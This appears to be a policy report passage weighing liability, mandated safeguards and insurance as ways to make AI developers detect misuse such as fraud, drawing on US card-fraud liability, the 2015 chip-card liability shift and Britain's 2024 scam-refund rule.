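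Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of records in *Catastrophic Liability*. They argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability, and they cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. Both accounts could be right for different companies, since records help a developer that fixed the problems it found but hurt one that released the model anyway. Misuse detection doesn't fit neatly into either case, because even a careful developer will have records of suspicious accounts it decided not to close.

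Lawsuits also reveal information that companies would prefer to keep private. Ramakrishnan notes that American car owners' lawsuits have helped start safety recalls, and that families suing OpenAI over suicides have alleged that it compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The allegations are unproven, but few outsiders would have heard them without the lawsuits. Liability may therefore expose more of the existing evidence while discouraging companies from creating new evidence.

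### The judgment-proof problem

A company cannot pay more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs victims ten times its assets or a hundred times. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Shavell that Ramakrishnan cites. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could help cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows each programme's cost plus the expected damage, first for society and then for the developer under strict liability, whose losses are capped at $5 billion.

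| Safety programme | Price ($m) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society ($m) | Expected cost to developer ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but the developer saves money by choosing the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a better incentive, because a developer that has taken enough care can survive the catastrophe without paying. This works if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, since that programme costs $50 million and the basic one would cost the developer $60 million in all. It fails if the court would require the comprehensive programme, because the developer would choose the basic programme and risk liability rather than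 spend $200 million to avoid an expected bill of $60 million.

Managers may fear bankruptcy more than this arithmetic implies, and Ramakrishnan points out that a company's lawyers can use the prospect of a negligence defence to argue for better safeguards. But after a catastrophe, the threat of a ruinous judgment might lead the developer to take even greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive it.

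Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also accepts that compensation fails when the losses are more than enough to bankrupt the developer. It recommends punitive damages, which Weil would apply to smaller incidents that could have been much worse. This works only if a smaller incident comes first, and the first serious attack with a biological weapon might be the catastrophe itself.

Losses from ordinary fraud wouldn't exhaust a large developer's assets, but a single successful fraud ring could exhaust those of a start-up that has a few million dollars in the bank and hosts somebody else's model.

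Liability also gives developers too little incentive to do research that benefits others, whatever the size of the loss. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a proponent of making liability the centrepiece of AI governance concedes that it cannot solve public-good problems such as safety research. If one developer invents and publishes a better way to recognise fraudsters, the method also protects people from fraud committed with competitors' models, but the inventor saves only the damages it would have paid itself.

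### Proposals to prescribe safeguards

A rule that requires safeguards in advance avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer must buy the comprehensive programme whether or not it could pay for the catastrophe. The rule can also require tests that a developer might otherwise avoid for fear of the results.

Ramakrishnan once thought liability should come first. In a 2024 newspaper article, he argued that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are emerging. He considers several ways to repair liability, such as extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harms or to hire independent auditors, but doubts they would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that work before anyone is hurt.

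Anthropic (2026) proposed such a system in June. Its framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for risks in four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator to examine their models and safeguards.

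Under Anthropic's proposal, if an evaluator found that a model still posed a significant catastrophic risk with its safeguards on, a government agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict the existing one. This would give the developer a reason to improve a weak misuse classifier before any attack. Anthropic left open whether the agency could impose these penalties itself or would have to ask a court.

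By October, Anthropic was lobbying for a bill based on the framework. The bill would let the government block a model that risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* gives the casualty threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the money did not affect their independence.

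Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses each of his legislative principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access like that of employees. These evaluators could presumably see how often a misuse classifier failed, which a developer's published summary might leave out.

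These proposals concentrate on the disasters for which liability works worst and barely address ordinary crime. It would take 200,000 frauds of $5,000 each to cause $1 billion in losses, and fraud is not among Anthropic's four areas of risk. Anthropic does not present its framework as a replacement for liability, and says that obeying federal rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption that it was careful. Fraud victims would therefore keep any legal claim they have now, though they may not have one.

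### How prescribed rules age

In an earlier essay, Amodei writes that AI legislation in 2023 and 2024 ran a high risk of being ineffective. Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous, he recalls, but could not tell what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Misuse detection also becomes outdated as criminals adapt to it. If a law required a particular classifier, fraudsters would know what they had to get past.

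Anthropic designed its framework to allow for change. Developers would write their own safety plans, and an agency would review at least once a year which companies the law covers. Anthropic also expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would miss some dangerous models.

Companies may also do no more than a minimum standard requires, which is more likely when lawmakers copy what the industry already does. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of AI legislation up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Penalties can also be too low to make companies comply. California's 2025 law on advanced AI limits fines to $1 million, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*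 (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). A large developer that cared only about the fine would ignore any duty that cost much more than that to meet.

Courts that apply negligence can require more care than is common practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found the owner careless, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A federal law that overrides state law could take away this power. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were considering a bill in September 2026 that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws. If that override reached ordinary damages claims, no one could require more than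 the federal standard.

Prescribed rules do not guarantee that a company will look for problems either. Kierans and colleagues describe research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. A developer could similarly run every test the law required and avoid any others it expected to fail.

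### Insurance

Insurance could in principle combine the strengths of liability and prescribed safeguards. An insurer that had to pay a developer's damages would want to know how well the developer detected misuse. It could inspect the classifier, charge more for a weak one, and refuse to cover a developer that did no monitoring. It could also update its requirements every year, much faster than a legislature could change the law. And because the policy would add to the money available for victims, it would take larger damages to make the developer judgment-proof.

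In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare this with the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. They have a commercial interest, since Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Trout has consulted for it. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a more recent precedent. In the 2010s, insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks because they could not assess the risk, and security measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) became standard as a result.

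The quality of a misuse classifier is much harder for an insurer to judge than whether a company uses multi-factor authentication. The insurer would need to know how many harmful requests the classifier misses, how much financial loss each one causes, and how often a victim could make the developer pay. Developers have seldom paid such claims, so insurers have little history from which to work out a premium. Ramakrishnan adds that general-purpose models have so many possible misuses that the risks are hard to foresee and therefore hard to insure. Several developers could also face losses at the same time, because one new way of evading safeguards might work on all their models.

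A badly priced insurance policy could make detection worse. Suppose an insurer pays 90 percent of each claim and charges every developer the same premium. A developer liable for all misuse losses would then bear only 10 percent of them. In the model of detection spending, its annual spending would fall from $32 million to zero. To restore the incentive, the insurer would have to raise the premium when detection got worse, or insist on specific controls and check that they worked.

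Insurance also works only if developers are liable. In comments to a California working group on AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to its suggestion that insurance alone would make developers bear the costs they cause. A developer that owes victims nothing has no reason to insure against their claims. If a law forced it to buy a policy anyway, the policy would be cheap, because the insurer would also expect to pay nothing.

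Many established insurers have so far responded to AI risks by declining to cover them. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS describes this as regulating "by withdrawal", since insurers are refusing the risk instead of setting conditions for accepting it. The exclusions show that insurers are wary of AI in general, but they are weak evidence about misuse in particular. Most companies with corporate policies use AI rather than develop it, and their most likely claims concern mistakes by their own systems.

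Specialist firms are entering the AI insurance market as larger insurers withdraw. An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, names three other start-ups, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, competing to price AI risk and offer dedicated cover. The same author leaves open whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help their customers avoid liability through legal manoeuvres. This new market shows that some underwriters think they can price some AI risks, but a discount for developers that catch more fraudsters would be better evidence about misuse.

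Users eventually pay for a developer's insurance, even when it is well priced. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would make people pay twice, because many victims already have health insurance or similar cover and would also pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices. If the gain in safety were small, they would be worse off. The argument is good when applied to physical injuries but weaker for scams, since few people have insurance that replaces money they were tricked into sending.

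Private insurance cannot fully cover the largest losses. The United States dealt with this problem in nuclear power by capping operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident could cause. Preventing losses above the cap depends on inspection and regulation.

### The facts in dispute

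Supporters of liability, critics who expect refusals and silence, and advocates of prescribed safeguards could all accept the arithmetic above and still disagree about policy, because they assume different facts. Their most important disagreement is about how companies would respond to paying for other people's crimes. Supporters expect companies to build more accurate detection, while the critics expect them to turn away honest customers. The blocking example shows that a company could do either, depending on how much it earns from the customers it would lose.

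They also differ on how often a victim could connect a loss to a particular developer. If victims can rarely do this, liability will neither improve detection much nor cause many extra refusals. How often victims can do it depends partly on whether developers keep the necessary records, which in turn depends on whether developers respond to liability by monitoring more or by making sure they know less.

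People also disagree about whether financial pressure would improve detection. Liability and prescribed safeguards can both work only if developers could catch substantially more misuse by trying harder. If they couldn't, a developer under pressure could reduce its losses only by refusing more people.

Finally, nobody knows how much of the loss from misuse will come from many small crimes and how much from a few enormous ones. Liability works well for small crimes, but the case for prescribing safeguards in advance is strongest if most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes.

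## How liability for card fraud shaped banks' detection systems

American banks have had to refund most card fraud since the 1970s, and they now use software to estimate the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Supporters of AI liability cite this example because the duty to refund seems to explain why banks adopted the software. Liability did give banks a reason to detect fraud, but it doesn't explain when they adopted the software, and banks have since passed much of the loss to shops and customers.

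### The limits on cardholders' losses

Under a law the U.S. Congress passed in 1970, a credit card holder owes at most $50 when someone else uses the card without permission, and nothing for any use after she reports the card missing. To charge her more, the issuer (the bank that gave her the card) must prove that she authorised the payment.

Under the debit card rules that Congress passed in 1978, a cardholder's liability depends on how quickly she reports the loss. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* sets out the limits. She owes up to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is gone, and up to $500 if she takes longer. If a statement shows the theft and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can lose everything the thief takes after that.

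Suppose a thief steals a customer's card on Monday, and she notices that day but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she owes $500, because a prompt report would have stopped the larger payment. If the thief spends the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150. The bank cannot charge her more for being careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. The law therefore gives customers a reason to report fraud quickly, but leaves the businesses that handle the payment to bear nearly all the cost of preventing it.

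### One disputed payment

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard decide by contract which business pays for a fraudulent purchase. Suppose a thief copies a woman's debit card and uses the copy to buy a $400 television. The shop's terminal sends a payment request to the shop's bank, which passes it through the network to the woman's bank. Her bank approves the payment within seconds, and the thief leaves with the television.

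The woman finds the payment on her statement and calls her bank. According to America's Credit Unions' *Regulatory Agencies Outline Regulation E Pitfalls*, the bank can't make her file a police report or contact the shop before it investigates. It has 10 business days to finish, or 45 calendar days in most cases if it credits her account with the $400 to spend in the meantime. If it concludes that she didn't make the payment, she keeps the money, less any small amount the law lets the bank charge her.

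Her bank then checks who is liable under the network's rules. If the shop is liable, her bank files a chargeback to recover the $400 from the shop's bank, which then takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence, such as a record that its terminal read the card's chip. If her bank is liable, it absorbs the loss. When a thief types a stolen card number into a website, the merchant generally pays, as Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) note in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*.

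None of this requires anyone to find the thief or hire a lawyer, and the woman doesn't need to know how the thief copied her card.

### American and British cash machines

The best-known evidence that liability affects bank security comes from Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who compared American and British cash machines in the early 1990s. In the American case *Judd v Citibank*, the bank insisted that a customer had made several withdrawals she denied making. According to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, the judge ruled against the bank because its claim that its systems were infallible put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud. British banks told customers that nobody could withdraw money without the card and PIN, so anyone who complained must be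 lying, mistaken or the victim of a relative.

American bankers told Anderson that customers' false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted that American liability rules would lead to a huge number of such claims.

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* draws on Anderson's interviews with former bank employees and criminals, and on his analysis of victims' statements. Most of the frauds exploited mistakes in design and management, and few involved broken codes. For example, bank staff stole cards and PINs, and usually withdrew the money near the victim's home. British banks took the location as a sign that the customer had been careless. Because they turned complaints away, they kept no central record of them and couldn't follow patterns of fraud. In 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily withdrawals. As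 customers sued, the admitted rate rose to one in 34,000, more than 40 times as high.

In one case, a police constable came home from holiday to find six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he didn't remember making. When he complained, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed between 150 and 200 other disputed transactions that the bank had never investigated. The court convicted the constable, but an appeal court later cleared him.

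These accounts are good evidence that the burden of proof affects whether a bank investigates. A bank that must refund a customer has to find out what happened, but if it can refuse, it may learn nothing from her complaint.

Anderson's claim about spending has weaker support. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson wrote that American banks suffered much less fraud than European ones despite spending less on security, because they spent it more effectively. If that is right, liability improved the quality of banks' security without increasing their budgets. But Anderson gives no figures, and the supporting evidence in the earlier papers concerns one device, a secure computer for handling PINs. British banks bought these machines, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. Anderson argues that British banks wanted to be able to cite the machines when they fought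 customers' claims, whereas American banks would have gained only from a real reduction in fraud, and most saw no point in paying for the device.

That account of how liability discourages security for show is plausible, but *Why Cryptosystems Fail* had earlier treated the same gap as a weakness of American banks. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had installed the device, and Anderson suggested that the others found it too expensive, too hard to install, or unavailable from IBM. Nobody has shown that American banks had smaller total security budgets than British banks, counting staff, cameras and investigations.

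The two countries' banks, courts and criminals also differ in many ways, which complicates the comparison. Anderson was not neutral either, since customers suing British banks had hired him as an expert. Later figures point in the opposite direction. The Atlanta Fed (2020) reported that Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, had found the rate of in-person card fraud in the United States to be more than three times the rate in Australia, France or Britain in 2012, 2015 and 2016. American cardholders still had strong legal protection in those years. One cause of the higher fraud rate was that American banks and shops were slow to adopt chip cards.

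### How transaction scoring works

Before approving a payment, the bank uses a scoring system to estimate the probability that it is fraudulent. The system compares the payment with the card's history, including the usual amounts, places, times and kinds of shop. A $400 television may be a normal purchase for one customer but unusual for another who has bought only groceries and petrol, particularly if somebody used her card 500 miles away an hour earlier. The bank approves payments with low scores, declines those with high scores, and may text the customer about those in between.

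Banks once relied mainly on fixed rules, such as flagging any card with more than a certain number of purchases in a day. In 1992 HNC Software, a Californian company, began selling Falcon, which scored payments for fraud risk using a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit past payments the bank has already labelled as legitimate or fraudulent. Large American issuers adopted Falcon during the 1990s, and similar systems later spread to debit cards and online shops.

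Banks learn of past frauds largely through customers' disputes. Once a bank confirms that a customer didn't make a payment, it can use that payment as a training example. The duty to refund gives banks data on fraud as well as a motive to detect it, because customers who expect their money back have a good reason to report fraud. A British bank that turned away customers who disputed payments in 1992 also lost the information that a scoring system would have needed.

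Fraud is hard to detect accurately because it is rare. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, 0.12 percent of large issuers' debit payments were fraudulent in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs, and Covered Issuer and Merchant Fraud Losses*. That is 1,200 frauds in a million payments. Suppose a system catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest payments. It will catch 960 frauds and flag almost 10,000 honest payments, about ten for every fraud it catches.

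### Liability, volume and cheaper computers

When HNC began selling Falcon in 1992, the credit card liability limit was 22 years old and the debit rules were 14. Banks had no new legal reason to buy a neural network, so something else must explain the timing. Computers had become cheaper, and people were making far more card payments.

These causes reinforce one another. Suppose a scoring system costs $5 million a year and prevents fraud worth one basis point (a hundredth of a percent) of a bank's card payments. A bank that bears all of its card fraud gains from buying the system once its card payments exceed $50 billion a year. A bank that bears half of the fraud needs more than $100 billion. A bank that bears none would never buy the system to save on losses, however cheap it became. Liability therefore helps explain why banks bought these systems at all, while cheaper computing and rising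 card volume help explain when they did so.

A comparison within one country avoids some of the problems with Anderson's. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Tyler Moore, a security researcher at the University of Tulsa, divides the FBI's records of cybercrime complaints by who usually pays for the losses. He reports that losses in 2023 came to $628 million for crimes where banks and other intermediaries usually pay, and $11.5 billion for crimes where victims usually do. Moore concludes that intermediaries control fraud well when they have to pay for it, and that criminals have moved to crimes where intermediaries don't have to pay.

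The gap is probably much smaller than those figures imply. A customer whose bank has refunded her has little reason to complain to the FBI, which recorded only $174 million of credit card and cheque fraud in 2023. The Federal Reserve Board found that fraud losses on large issuers' debit cards that year were 0.176% of spending. Americans spent $4.7 trillion on debit and prepaid cards, mostly on cards from large issuers, so fraud on those cards must have exceeded $4 billion. A bank can also spot unusual card use more easily than it can tell that a customer's new investment is fake.

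Comparing small-business accounts with consumer accounts could provide a better test of liability's effect. Small businesses use the same banks as consumers but don't have the same legal protection from fraudulent transfers, as PIRG's *To lessen online banking risks, lessen consumer liability risks* points out. If banks detect fraud more accurately on consumer accounts than on comparable business accounts, liability would be a likely reason.

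The Federal Reserve Board found that large issuers bore 59.8 percent of debit card fraud losses in 2011 and 28.3 percent in 2023. Multiplying each group's share by the total fraud rate gives the loss that group bore.

| Who paid | Loss per $10,000 of payments, 2011 | Loss per $10,000 of payments, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
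| Everyone | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Total fraud more than doubled while the banks' own losses hardly changed. This could be because banks concentrated on the fraud they pay for, but online payments also grew quickly over the same period. Merchants generally pay for online fraud, so their losses would have risen even if banks had worked equally hard on every kind of fraud.

The increase for cardholders is harder to explain. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, found no change in consumer protection law or network rules between 2011 and 2021 that would account for it. Customers may have become slower to report fraud, or banks may have become stricter about refunds. If banks became stricter, they reduced their share of the losses without any change in the law.

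Banks also collect money for fraud through the fees that merchants pay on each purchase. The Federal Reserve Board's *Average Debit Card Interchange Fee by Payment Card Network* lists a cap on large issuers' debit fees of 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the payment, with one more cent allowed for issuers that meet fraud-prevention standards. The extra cent could bring in about $600 million a year if every large issuer qualified. The 0.05 percent comes to $5 on every $10,000 of payments, almost exactly what issuers lost to fraud on the same amount in 2023. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* argues that these fees make merchants pay for the banks' fraud losses in advance.

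The fee doesn't remove the incentive to detect fraud, though the complaint is fair about who bears the cost. A bank receives the same 0.05 percent however well it detects fraud, so it still saves a dollar for every dollar of its own losses it prevents. Fees can help pay for detection, but the bank has a reason to make detection work because it is liable for losses.

### The chip-card liability shift of October 2015

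A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working card. A chip creates a new code for each payment, which makes copying nearly useless. American banks had to issue chip cards and shops had to buy terminals to read them, and neither gained much unless the other acted too.

The card networks used liability to persuade American shops to install chip terminals. From 1 October 2015, a shop without one had to pay for fraud committed with counterfeit copies of chip cards. The card's issuer still paid if both sides had adopted chips or if neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020. Hayashi found that the share of in-person payments made by chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022. This is strong evidence that shifting liability can spread a specific security measure. Governments in other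 countries had often promoted or required chips instead, and by 2022 almost every in-person payment in western Europe used one.

The effect on fraud was much less impressive. The table compares debit payments on networks that traditionally relied on signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, with those on networks that traditionally relied on PINs, such as Star and Pulse. The 2023 figures come from *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi 2026).

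| In-person debit fraud, in basis points | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Counterfeit fraud on the signature networks fell to 6.6 basis points by 2017 and then returned to its old level. One reason may be that criminals got around the chip. They copied stripes with devices hidden in cash machines and petrol pumps, then made cards with deliberately damaged chips, because a terminal that can't read a chip may fall back to the stripe.

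Fraud with lost and stolen cards tripled on the signature networks. A PIN helps stop a thief who has the real card, but a chip alone does not. Many countries introduced chips and PINs together, but the American signature networks kept signatures and stopped requiring even those in 2018. Banks were liable for much of this fraud, but presumably chose to tolerate it because they thought some customers would switch to another card if they had to remember a PIN.

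The rule also gave shops little reason to do more than install the terminal, because once they had, the issuer again bore the cost of counterfeit cards.

Chips did not protect payments in which the buyer types in a card number. Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, reported that online and telephone fraud rose sharply when Britain, France and Australia introduced chip cards, though it later began to fall in Britain and France. Anderson argued in *Failures on fraud* that Europe's chip programme had diverted fraud without stopping it.

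*Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip Cards* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the US remote fraud rate rose gradually over the decade, without the same immediate surge. Between 2021 and 2023, however, the rate on PIN networks rose by more than 10 basis points, and merchants' losses from remote fraud on those networks more than doubled, from 5.4 to 12.8 basis points. PIN networks carry only about 5 percent of remote debit spending, but by 2023 remote fraud rates on both kinds of debit network were higher than Australia's 19.2 basis points and the European Economic Area's 10.3.

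The gradual increase makes it hard to say how much American fraud the chips displaced, because online shopping was growing anyway. Remote purchases rose from 9.6 percent of debit and prepaid card payments in 2009 to 34.4 percent in 2023. Remote fraud kept growing even though merchants were already liable for most of it, which shows that making somebody pay isn't enough. The networks had put the loss on merchants, who had less of the information needed to prevent it than card issuers did. An online shop sees only its own orders, while the issuer sees everything the customer does with her card.

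### Wrongly declined payments

When a bank declines a legitimate payment, the shop may lose a sale and the customer may be left unable to pay. The bank loses only its fee, which for a large issuer is at most 27 cents on a $100 debit payment.

Suppose the goods in a $100 sale cost the shop $80. If the bank is liable for fraud, it risks losing $100 to earn 27 cents, so it does best to decline any payment with more than about a 0.3 percent chance of being fraudulent. If the shop is liable, it risks losing $80 of goods to earn $20 of profit, so it refuses the order only if the chance of fraud is above 20 percent. The bank is far more cautious because, like a fully liable AI developer, it bears little of the cost of its false positives.

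The risk of losing customers makes banks less cautious, and it would do the same to AI developers. It also gives banks a reason to find less disruptive ways to check suspicious purchases. A text message asking the customer to confirm a purchase can stop a thief and takes an honest customer a few seconds to answer.

Official statistics leave out honest payments that issuers declined. In its debit card surveys, the Federal Reserve asks issuers about chargebacks, fraud losses and the cost of preventing fraud, but the topics listed in the Board's *Reports and Data Collections* do not include these declines. A fall in fraud could therefore mean that scoring had become more accurate or only that banks were declining more payments.

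### Why card losses are easy to allocate

A fraudulent card payment appears on a statement with an amount, a date and the name of a shop. It belongs to a single account at a single bank, so it is clear which bank issued the card and how much the victim lost. Because the loss is purely financial, a refund repairs nearly all of the damage, which it could not do for an injury. Customers often notice the fraud within weeks and have a reason to report it at once, and their reports reach the company that runs the scoring system. An AI developer, by contrast, rarely hears what its users did to their victims.

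Card rules also have a fairly clear boundary, because they protect customers only from payments they didn't authorise. In April 2024, Moore paid a $789.99 request sent through PayPal after mistaking a text message from his spouse for confirmation that it was genuine. He disputed the payment the next evening, but PayPal closed the case 18 minutes later because he had made the payment himself, and neither PayPal nor his bank refunded him. The rules don't protect a customer who sends $5,000 to a fraudster either, although British banks now have to refund many such customers.

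## What mandatory scam refunds did to fraud in Britain

Britain's refund rule for bank-transfer scams is the best available test of what intermediaries do when they must pay for somebody else's deception.

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster, perhaps posing as the victim's bank, a seller or a lover, persuades the victim to transfer money to an account the fraudster controls. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which wrote the refund rule, commissioned this evaluation of it.

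These scams resemble AI misuse more than card theft does. A thief with a stolen card makes a payment that the card's owner never asked for. In a transfer scam, the account holder logs in on her own phone, passes every security check and tells the bank to pay. The bank's service works as designed, as a chatbot does when it writes a fluent message for a fraudster. Both the scams and AI misuse are hard to detect because the requests look legitimate. One firm told Frontier Economics that prevention of small, one-off purchase scams was "almost non-existent".

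Each transfer involves a sending firm, whose customer is the victim, and a receiving firm, whose customer is the fraudster or a "mule" who lets the fraudster use an account. The receiving firm is in much the same position as an AI developer, since it serves the wrongdoer and has no relationship with the victim. Its response to the rule is therefore the most relevant part of the evidence.

### The October 2024 rule

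Many large banks had refunded some victims under a voluntary code since 2019. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost. Firms outside the code, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, refunded 17 percent. The firm that sent the victim's payment paid these refunds, and the firm that received it generally paid nothing.

The new rule requires refunds of up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The sending firm refunds the customer and recovers half from the receiving firm. If a customer sends £5,000 to a fraudster, each firm pays about £2,500. The rule is a form of strict liability, and it changed some firms' incentives much more than others'.

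| Firm's role | Share of losses it paid before | Share of refundable losses it pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Sending firm in the code | 49–85% | 50% |
| Sending firm outside the code | Usually little | 50% |
| Receiving firm | Generally none | 50% |

The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It leaves out international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most payments between a customer's own accounts, and disputes with genuine sellers over poor goods. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 from each refund.

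A firm can also refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam or by failing to report it promptly. It cannot apply this exception or the £100 deduction to a customer whose vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself.

### What firms changed

Frontier Economics used the PSR's legal powers to collect data from 23 firms that handle about 95 percent of payments on Faster Payments, Britain's instant-transfer system. It also interviewed 25 organisations, including 11 payment firms. Twenty firms reported doing more in-house monitoring of outgoing payments since 2023, often with machine learning. About 15 had changed their warnings to customers, about 12 intervened with customers more often, and eight had started holding risky payments while they investigated. About eight had set up a new team or hired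 more staff.

Firms outside the old code, which faced the largest new costs, made somewhat bigger changes. Six of the 12 had introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 firms in the code. One firm outside the code expected its annual losses to rise to as much as £20 million. Its chief executive led a review that produced new detection models, a system for holding payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm called the need to reduce its financial risk "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about 50 percent below its forecast.

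The clearest change among members of the code was in how they treated incoming money. One large bank said the rule had not changed its plans for outgoing payments, since it already refunded its customers. But the prospect of paying half the loss on incoming scams had given its staff "greater ammunition" when they asked for money to find mule accounts, and the bank introduced a new detection system for incoming transfers. This is good evidence for the incentive argument, because the bank responded mainly where its share of the losses had risen.

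The refund rule can explain only part of other improvements. One large firm spent £3.6 million on staff, which increased its capacity to prevent these scams by 42 percent. By 2025 it was detecting 53 percent of attempted scam payments by value, up from about 37 percent in 2021. But it had begun investing in 2021, three years before refunds became compulsory.

A firm can detect more fraud without becoming more accurate. One firm outside the code reported that its weekly alerts had risen by 207 percent and the value of the fraud it prevented by 193 percent. It was therefore preventing slightly less fraud per alert than before, and it caught more fraud because its investigators checked more payments. That benefits victims, but it also causes more delays for honest customers unless the investigators work quickly.

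One bank updated its app to show customers whether the bank was really calling them, and added new rules for spotting payments typical of scams in which fraudsters impersonate the bank. Reports of these scams fell by more than 70 percent.

### Losses in the first year

The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms to use as a control group. It compared losses before and after the rule with a regression:

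*losses in month t* = α + β₁ × *transition* + β₂ × *after* + *summer effects* + *error*

Here α is the average monthly loss from April to December 2023. The *transition* term covers January to September 2024, when firms knew the final rule and could prepare for it, and *after* covers October 2024 to September 2025. The summer effects account for higher losses from June to September each year. Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months of paying, so that it treated both periods alike.

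The estimate of β₂ was a fall in losses of £6.1 million a month, or 21 percent, which is £73 million a year. Different assumptions about the transition period gave monthly falls of £5.5 million to £7.0 million. Because people were making more transfers, losses fell faster as a share of payments, from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent.

The number of scam payments fell from 39,600 to 34,700 a month. Using Frontier Economics' assumption of 1.7 payments per scam, that is about 35,000 fewer scams a year. The improvement may not have lasted, since scam payments rose to 44,600 in June 2025, above their 2023 peak. Low-value purchase scams caused much of the increase, and some firms said that fraudsters were splitting large payments into smaller ones to avoid setting off alarms.

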